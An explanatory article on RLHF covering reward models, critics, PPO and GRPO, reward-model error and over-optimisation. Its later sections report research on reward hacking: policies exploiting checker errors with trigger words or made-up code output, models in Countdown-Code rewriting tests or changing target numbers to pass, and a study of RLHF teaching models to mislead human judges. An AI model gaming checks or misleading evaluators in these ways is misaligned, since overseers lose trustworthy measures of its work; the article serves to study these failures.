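# Reward-model error and reward hacking in RLHF, and whether the value function can correct it

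## What do the reward model and the value function do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can readily tell which of two answers is better. People cannot grade the hundreds of thousands of answers that a training run produces, so engineers first train a separate network, the reward model, to imitate human judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, and training tends to push the language model towards answers that it wrongly scores highly. Many RLHF systems also contain a critic, a network that predicts, part-way through an answer, what reward the rest of it will bring. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose that a better critic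 can absorb or correct some of the reward model's errors. Judging that proposal requires knowing fairly precisely what each network receives, what it outputs and where its training signal comes from.

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which extended the method of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them. The fine-tuned model was the starting policy, which is the reinforcement-learning term for the language model under training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

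### From preference pairs to a score

For the reward model, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer puts out a single number $R(x,y)$ in place of next-token probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices:

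$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers either response. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

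The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other response, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The gradient pushes the preferred response's score up and the other one down.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI trained the 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, using a single pass because the model quickly overfitted with more. Reward models normally stay frozen after this training, while the policy trains against them.

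### Text generation as a decision process

The InstructGPT paper describes the reinforcement-learning stage as a single step in which the policy responds to a prompt with a whole response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls this the completion level and contrasts it with the token level, where each token is a separate action. A critic that scores unfinished text makes sense only at the token level.

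*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the token-level version. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is $s_t$ with $a_t$ appended. The only randomness comes from the policy's sampling. The reward model gives a score only at the final token, usually a special end-of-sequence token.

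Most systems add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that training started from. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the starting model and $T$ for the last token, the reward at each token, in the form that *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives, is

$$r_t = R(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}[t=T] \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives to the token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and $q_t$ is the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to the same token. A token that has become more probable than it was under the starting model lowers the reward, and one that has become less probable raises it. Over the policy's own samples the logarithm averages out to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is never negative. Summed over the response,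 the rewards give the quantity that the whole procedure maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

OpenAI added the KL penalty to InstructGPT to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, and set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, but found that a smaller coefficient of 0.0325 worked better with its largest reward models, which had 70 billion parameters. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) plots the per-token rewards for one generated summary, which are 4.50 at the end token and only KL penalties at all the others.

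### Value, advantage and bootstrapping

One number at the end of several hundred tokens gives little guidance about which tokens deserved it. Reinforcement learning deals with this through a set of quantities that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define for simulated robots and that carry over to text unchanged. The return from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come. (Many formulas include a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks distant rewards. InstructGPT applied no discount, so $\gamma$ is 1 here and drops out.)

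$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The value function is the expected return from a partial response if the current policy finishes it, and the action value $Q$ is the same expectation once the next token is fixed as well. The advantage of a token is the difference between them:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G_t \mid s_t\big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G_t \mid s_t, a_t\big], \qquad A^{\pi} = Q^{\pi} - V^{\pi}$$

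The true value $V^\pi$ depends on the policy $\pi$, so the value of the same text changes as training goes on. For example, half a proof has a higher value under a policy that can complete it. Nobody can compute $V^\pi$ exactly, because it averages over every possible continuation, so a network $V_\phi$, called the critic, estimates it.

Each policy update raises the log-probability of a token in proportion to its estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$, or lowers it if the estimate is negative. Using raw scores instead would make the updates noisier. For example, if every answer to an easy prompt scores between 5 and 6, raw scores push all of them up, and the small, informative differences between answers are hard to detect. Subtracting a baseline, here the critic's prediction, removes what the scores have in common.

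That leaves the problem of estimating the advantage from a single sampled response. The simplest estimate is the one-step error, also known as the temporal-difference error, which measures how far the critic's prediction moved when one token was added:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the value there is 0. Everywhere else this estimate relies on the critic's later prediction in place of the reward that eventually arrived, a practice called bootstrapping. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper, blends the one-step error at a token with those that follow it:

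$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

$\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate is the one-step error alone, which uses as much bootstrapping as possible. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate becomes $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$, the reward actually received minus the critic's prediction. Lower values of $\lambda$ make the estimates less noisy but bias them whenever the critic is wrong.

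In a made-up example, a three-token response receives a final score of 2.0 and no KL penalty. The critic predicts 1.0 from the prompt alone, 1.6 after the first token and 1.2 after the second.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Reward | One-step error | Advantage at λ = 1 | at λ = 0.95 | at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.94 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.36 | −0.4 |
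| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.80 | +0.8 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the second token becomes more likely, because the response received a higher reward than the critic predicted at that point. At $\lambda = 0$ it becomes less likely, because the critic's prediction fell when the token appeared. The reward model's output is the same in both cases.

With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score keeps most of its weight over three tokens but loses almost all of it over a long response. In a response of 200 tokens, it enters the first token's advantage with weight $0.95^{199}$, about 0.00004, and nearly everything else in that estimate comes from the critic. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy that sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. The weight on the actual return then stays above roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$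 however long the response, which is 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

### One step of PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard algorithm for training a policy and a critic together. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical PPO system as having four language models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the frozen reference copy. In each step, the policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts (512 responses in InstructGPT). The reward model scores each finished response, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic estimates a value at each token. GAE combines these into one advantage per token, and PPO then updates the policy and the critic.

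The policy's update starts from the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the batch was written, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

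With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value InstructGPT used, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% brings no further gain, and neither does lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20%. Changes in the wrong direction still count in full. Clipping lets the algorithm take several gradient steps on the same batch without ruining the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with no limit averaged −0.39. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the starting model.

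The critic's update is ordinary regression. Its loss is the squared distance between its prediction and a target that stays fixed during the update:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\big)^2\Big], \qquad \hat{V}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_\phi(s_t)$$

The advantage in the target may use its own $\lambda$. When this $\lambda$ is 1, the target is the return $G_t$. If a 300-token response scores 4.5, every partial version of it gets a target of 4.5 minus the remaining KL penalties, even those that end in a mistake the response later recovered from. A single response therefore gives almost no information about which of its tokens were good. The critic can learn this only from many responses, by fitting similar beginnings that led to different scores.

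The value function usually starts as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value function this way, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* do the same. The copy is only a rough start because the reward model was trained only on finished responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* shows a newly initialized value function giving negative values at most tokens and a sensible value only at the end. As training proceeds, the value function begins to behave like a token-by-token reward model.

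### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and gets its baseline by sampling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in that paper), the reward model scores them all, and every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

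GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. If four responses to a prompt score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so every token of the best response gets an advantage of about 1.6, however much that token contributed to the score. If all the responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the scores do not change the policy. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division because it gives groups different weights depending on how much their scores vary. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, which simplifies the advantage calculation.

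DeepSeek dropped the critic in GRPO for practical reasons. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to memory and computation, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), removing the critic saves one full set of model weights. In exchange, GRPO needs extra samples per prompt.

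RLHF used critics from the start because they reduce noise in the updates and give different tokens different credit. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned them after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which was trained with GRPO. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) supports this account. GRPO dominates its list of competitive open replications, and VC-PPO, a PPO variant that keeps the critic, is rare. Most of that work uses no learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer, and keeps learned reward models for general requests. A critic can be trained on either kind of reward, and much of the recent research on critics uses checkable answers.

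Interest in critics has since returned. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) lists eight recent papers that build on PPO's critic, several of them for long or structured tasks, and notes that advantages computed without a critic differ little between points in the same response. Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a critic is worth using. PPO generally led when each update used few responses, and GRPO usually caught up as the number grew. For command-line agents, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. All of these runs used automatic checks or simulator rewards, so they show what a critic adds when the reward is roughly right.

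### The two networks side by side

The reward model and the critic are easy to mix up because both turn text into a single number, they usually have the same architecture, and they often start from the same weights.

| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt and finished response | Prompt and partial response, at every token |
| Output | A score for the response | Expected future reward if the current policy finishes it |
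| Training data | People's comparisons of responses | The policy's own responses and the rewards they earned |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry | Squared error against the return |
| During reinforcement learning | Usually frozen | Updated along with the policy |

The reward model is usually frozen, but it can be updated. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on them, although most of OpenAI's comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* reports continuing to train the reward model on new samples from the policy, with a tenth of the data drawn from earlier rounds. The critic has to keep training because the quantity it estimates changes whenever the policy does.

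New comparisons can give a reward model new information about what people want, but human judgements reach the critic only through the reward model, either as scores or as inherited starting weights. The critic's regression target consists of the reward model's score, the KL penalties and, when the target's $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's own earlier predictions. Some developers do give the critic extra input that the policy lacks, as Wei and colleagues did with reference solutions. This helps the critic predict the reward, but it is still predicting the reward. If the reward model gives 4.5 to a flattering answer that no labeller would have endorsed, the critic is trained to predict 4.5.

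## How do reward models go wrong, and how does training exploit their errors?

A reward model's error does more damage when the policy can learn to repeat it. For example, a reward model might give a high score to a flattering answer that no labeller would have endorsed. If the flattery explains the score, each update makes flattery more common and the error spreads, but if nothing about the answer explains it, the policy has no pattern to repeat. The proxy reward of a response is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. The two most important properties of $X$ are whether features of the response predict it and how large it occasionally gets.

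### Random, systematic and extrapolation error

Random error is unrelated to any feature of the response. In RLHF it comes largely from people disagreeing. InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed about which answer was better, and people also disagree on questions with a definite answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), programmers judged whether programs were correct, and different people's verdicts correlated at only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

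Disagreement on this scale does less harm than one might expect, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of its 300,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on these labels still became steadily more useful as the number of comparisons grew. The mistakes cancel while the reward model trains, but afterwards the frozen network gives the same response the same score every time, so any noise it has absorbed is a fixed error. That error averages out over many different responses, but not over repeated scorings of the same one.

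Systematic errors in a reward model are tied to recognisable features of the response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists length, phrasing and style as typical examples, all of which a policy can easily adjust. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions optimised policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. To measure how much reward can come from wording alone, Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, and then had the policy's responses rephrased. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors.

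Some systematic errors come from the labellers. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers for being assertive, flattering or verbose. A reward model that accurately imitates these people will also reward those qualities, and more labels from the same people will not remove the error.

Extrapolation error appears on responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. It can arise when a feature that tracked quality in the training data stops tracking it elsewhere. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and its scores keep rising with length after the extra words have stopped helping.

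To measure this kind of error, researchers keep the judge fixed and change the responses. In a medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, summarised in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a weak language model graded answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share it marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training, while a stronger judge showed no such trend. The survey also covers a test by Zhou and colleagues of a language model that checks answers without a reference solution. It rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Unfamiliarity is probably only part of the explanation, since a strong model's mistakes are also harder to spot.

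### Why selection favours errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling: the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response has a proxy score of about $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$. Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of a score $u$ is quality:

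$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With equal variances the share is one half, so the winner is about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and the other 1.8 points of its score are error. The errors average zero across all 100 responses, but a response needs a high score to win, and a large positive error can raise its score as much as high quality can. A perfect judge would have picked a response 2.5 standard deviations better than average.

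| Responses to choose from | Winner's proxy score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

If the error has twice the spread of quality, only a fifth of the score reflects quality on average, so the highest-scoring of 100 responses has a score of 5.6 but a quality of 1.1. Under these assumptions, quality keeps rising with the number of responses, but by less than the score does.

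Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure repeatedly. PPO and GRPO raise the probability of responses that scored above the baseline, and those responses tend to have positive errors for the same reason that the best of 100 does. The policy then writes new responses, and an error recurs only if it is tied to a feature the policy can reproduce, such as length. An error specific to one paragraph usually does not recur.

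### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose this probability is $1/x^2$, so one response in a hundred has an error above 10, while quality is still normally distributed. A response with a proxy score above 10 then has an expected quality of only 0.2, compared with about 5 if the error were normal. For scores above 100, expected quality is 0.02, because almost every response with such a score is an ordinary one with an enormous error.

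*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this pattern holds generally when the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the reward threshold rises, the expected quality of responses that score above it falls back to the average. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

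One might hope that the KL penalty would prevent this by keeping the policy close to the starting model. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed rewards it need not. They construct a policy that behaves like the starting model, except that it gives a total probability of $c/t$ to responses with rewards above a threshold $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. If $q$ is the probability that these responses had before, the KL divergence is roughly

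$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q}$$

Suppose $c = 10$ and the tail is again $1/x^2$. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of these responses from one in a million to 1%, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). With a threshold of a million, the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. The average reward rises by 10 in both cases, but the average quality hardly changes because nearly all of the policy's responses are the same as before. If the rewards were normally distributed, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

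By the theorem, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. This holds even if the error depends on quality. A companion theorem covers the favourable case, where error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the quality of the optimal policy without bound.

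These results concern which policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome of real training depends on its dynamics. They also tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that this model overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have raised its score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. Current reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that the models' errors are independent of quality, as the favourable theorem requires.

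### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Testing whether optimisation eventually makes responses worse requires measuring their true quality at every stage, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, treating its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards. They ran PPO without a KL penalty except when testing the penalty's effect.

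As optimisation went on, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted a curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

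Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because its gold reward started higher, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any distance, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

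Random, independent, normal error, as in the best-of-100 example, could not make the gold reward fall while the proxy reward rose, so the decline must have another cause. The researchers expect the main cause to be extrapolation error, which arises as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy model was trained on. They interpret the $\beta$ term as measuring this error and $\alpha$ as reflecting the steady loss from random error, but the experiment does not separate the two.

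Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one, using an argument close to the best-of-100 example. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of $2M$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean, so no method of learning from the comparisons can be expected to find anything better. A policy within a KL divergence of $K$ also cannot gain more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. With $\sigma$ for the spread of quality and $p$ for the fraction of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt, the two limits combine into

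$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This suggests letting the policy's distance from the starting model grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size. Beyond that distance, the comparisons cannot support further improvement, and the policy risks over-optimising.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, $M$, grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The result held with a third of the labels reversed, although the fit was slightly looser. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, all written by the starting model, and did not train any policies.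 Their proxies therefore never scored the unfamiliar responses that reinforcement learning can produce.

### Adding errors to a correct reward

Researchers can also study reward errors by deliberately corrupting a correct reward. Most recent experiments do this on tasks such as arithmetic and programming, where an automatic check scores each response 1 or 0 and researchers know when a score is wrong. The results apply to learned reward models only by analogy.

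Suppose that the checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the answer looks like. If the correct reward is $r^*$, the average reward that the policy receives is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, removes the constant $\rho^+$, the rate at which wrong answers are accepted. The difference in expected reward between correct and wrong answers is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is the rate at which correct answers are rejected, but it keeps its sign. For example, accepting 20% of wrong answers at random and rejecting no correct ones leaves 80% of the difference. Random errors of this size should slow learning without changing what the policy learns.

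In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on one task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, then tested them on new problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
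| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic and random errors can be strictly compared at equal rates only at the start of training, because the policy changes the rate of a systematic error, while a random error rate stays where the experimenter sets it. Under the rule that accepted near misses, the checker was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The systematic errors did more damage even when they began at a much lower rate. Few responses contained "python" at first, but the rule that accepted them still destroyed both models' ability to do the task.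 Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the models' scores by 3 and 6 points.

The group calculation explains why learning stalls with "Certainly". If one of four wrong answers opens with that word, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so that answer gets an advantage of 1.7 and the others get −0.6. The policy soon opens every response this way. All the rewards are then 1 and all the advantages are 0, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. The arithmetic stays mostly right because the word does not interfere with it. With "python", however, the policy replaced the step-by-step calculation that had been giving correct answers with Python-like code and a made-up output.

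Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with 51 three-word triggers, each in its own training run. They measured how often the starting model used each phrase, and the phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a correct checker would have given to responses containing it. A positive value means that the phrase tends to occur in better answers. Four of the runs cover the main cases:

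| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to appear in good answers become more common, and learning stalls early. A phrase that tends to appear in bad answers disappears if it is rare, because correct answers without it get more reward, but the policy can settle on it if it is common. In the "reason step by" run, the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

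A systematic error is less harmful when it occurs less consistently. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the error. False rejections, even extreme ones, mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, held the error rate at 10% and changed only which errors occurred together. Their models wrote short programs, each graded by three unit tests. Qwen3 8B scored 0.884 with correct rewards, 0.883 when the results of all eight programs in a group were flipped together, and 0.852 when individual test results were flipped independently. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses every advantage, so with flip probability $p$ the average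 update is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, which preserves the comparison within the group. Independent flips distort that comparison. Most of these settings had only one or two runs. The researchers also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no consistent error to learn to exploit.

Random error can do more harm than this. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also tested random flips, which lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, depending on the model and the error rates. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. When learning is slower and training stops at a set time, the policy ends up worse. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimated error rates for existing reward models, including AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

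### When the policy finds an error

A policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the responses that trigger it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out the consequences for a simplified policy with a single prompt. In the simplest version, training changes the logit of a response $y$ (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

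$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)$$

A response that the starting policy almost never generates has little effect on training, even if the reward model badly overrates it, because the policy's probability $\pi(y)$ multiplies the advantage. Shang and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of errors in scoring such responses, but the bound weakens exponentially with the length of training.

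The same formula shows how an error can help. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 1% to an excellent response worth 1, 59% to a mediocre one worth 0.5, and 40% to a bad one worth 0. The average reward is 0.305. The logit of the mediocre response grows at a rate of 0.115 and that of the excellent one at 0.007, so at first training mostly strengthens the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average drops to 0.01, and only the excellent response's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that without such an error the policy can stay near mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. The number of errors a reward model makes is therefore a poor guide to the harm they will do.

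Experiments with planted errors also show that the starting policy matters. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) used a judge that accepted any answer outside the required box. A primed policy began exploiting this error at step 150, after about 300 unboxed answers had earned a reward. An unprimed policy left only 5 answers unboxed in 76,800 attempts and never exploited it. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in judges, and that training exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps.

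Fine-tuning on a few examples of cheating can lead a model to cheat later, during reinforcement learning, even if it would not have done so otherwise. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checks it in another. A model could solve the puzzle, change the target number or rewrite the test so that it always passed. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers repeated the experiment with the models that had not cheated, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, then cheated in 80% to 90% of their attempts during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. The fine-tuning also affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote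 the test, whereas the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without the examples, changed the target number.

Naturally occurring errors do not always get worse during training. Zhang trained a model on programming problems whose incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on unseen problems was unaffected. Gupta and Joshi, who describe this result, note that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

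### Can RLHF teach models to mislead people?

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was right by definition, but human judges make mistakes, and a policy could learn to exploit those too. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge responses from before and after PPO training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

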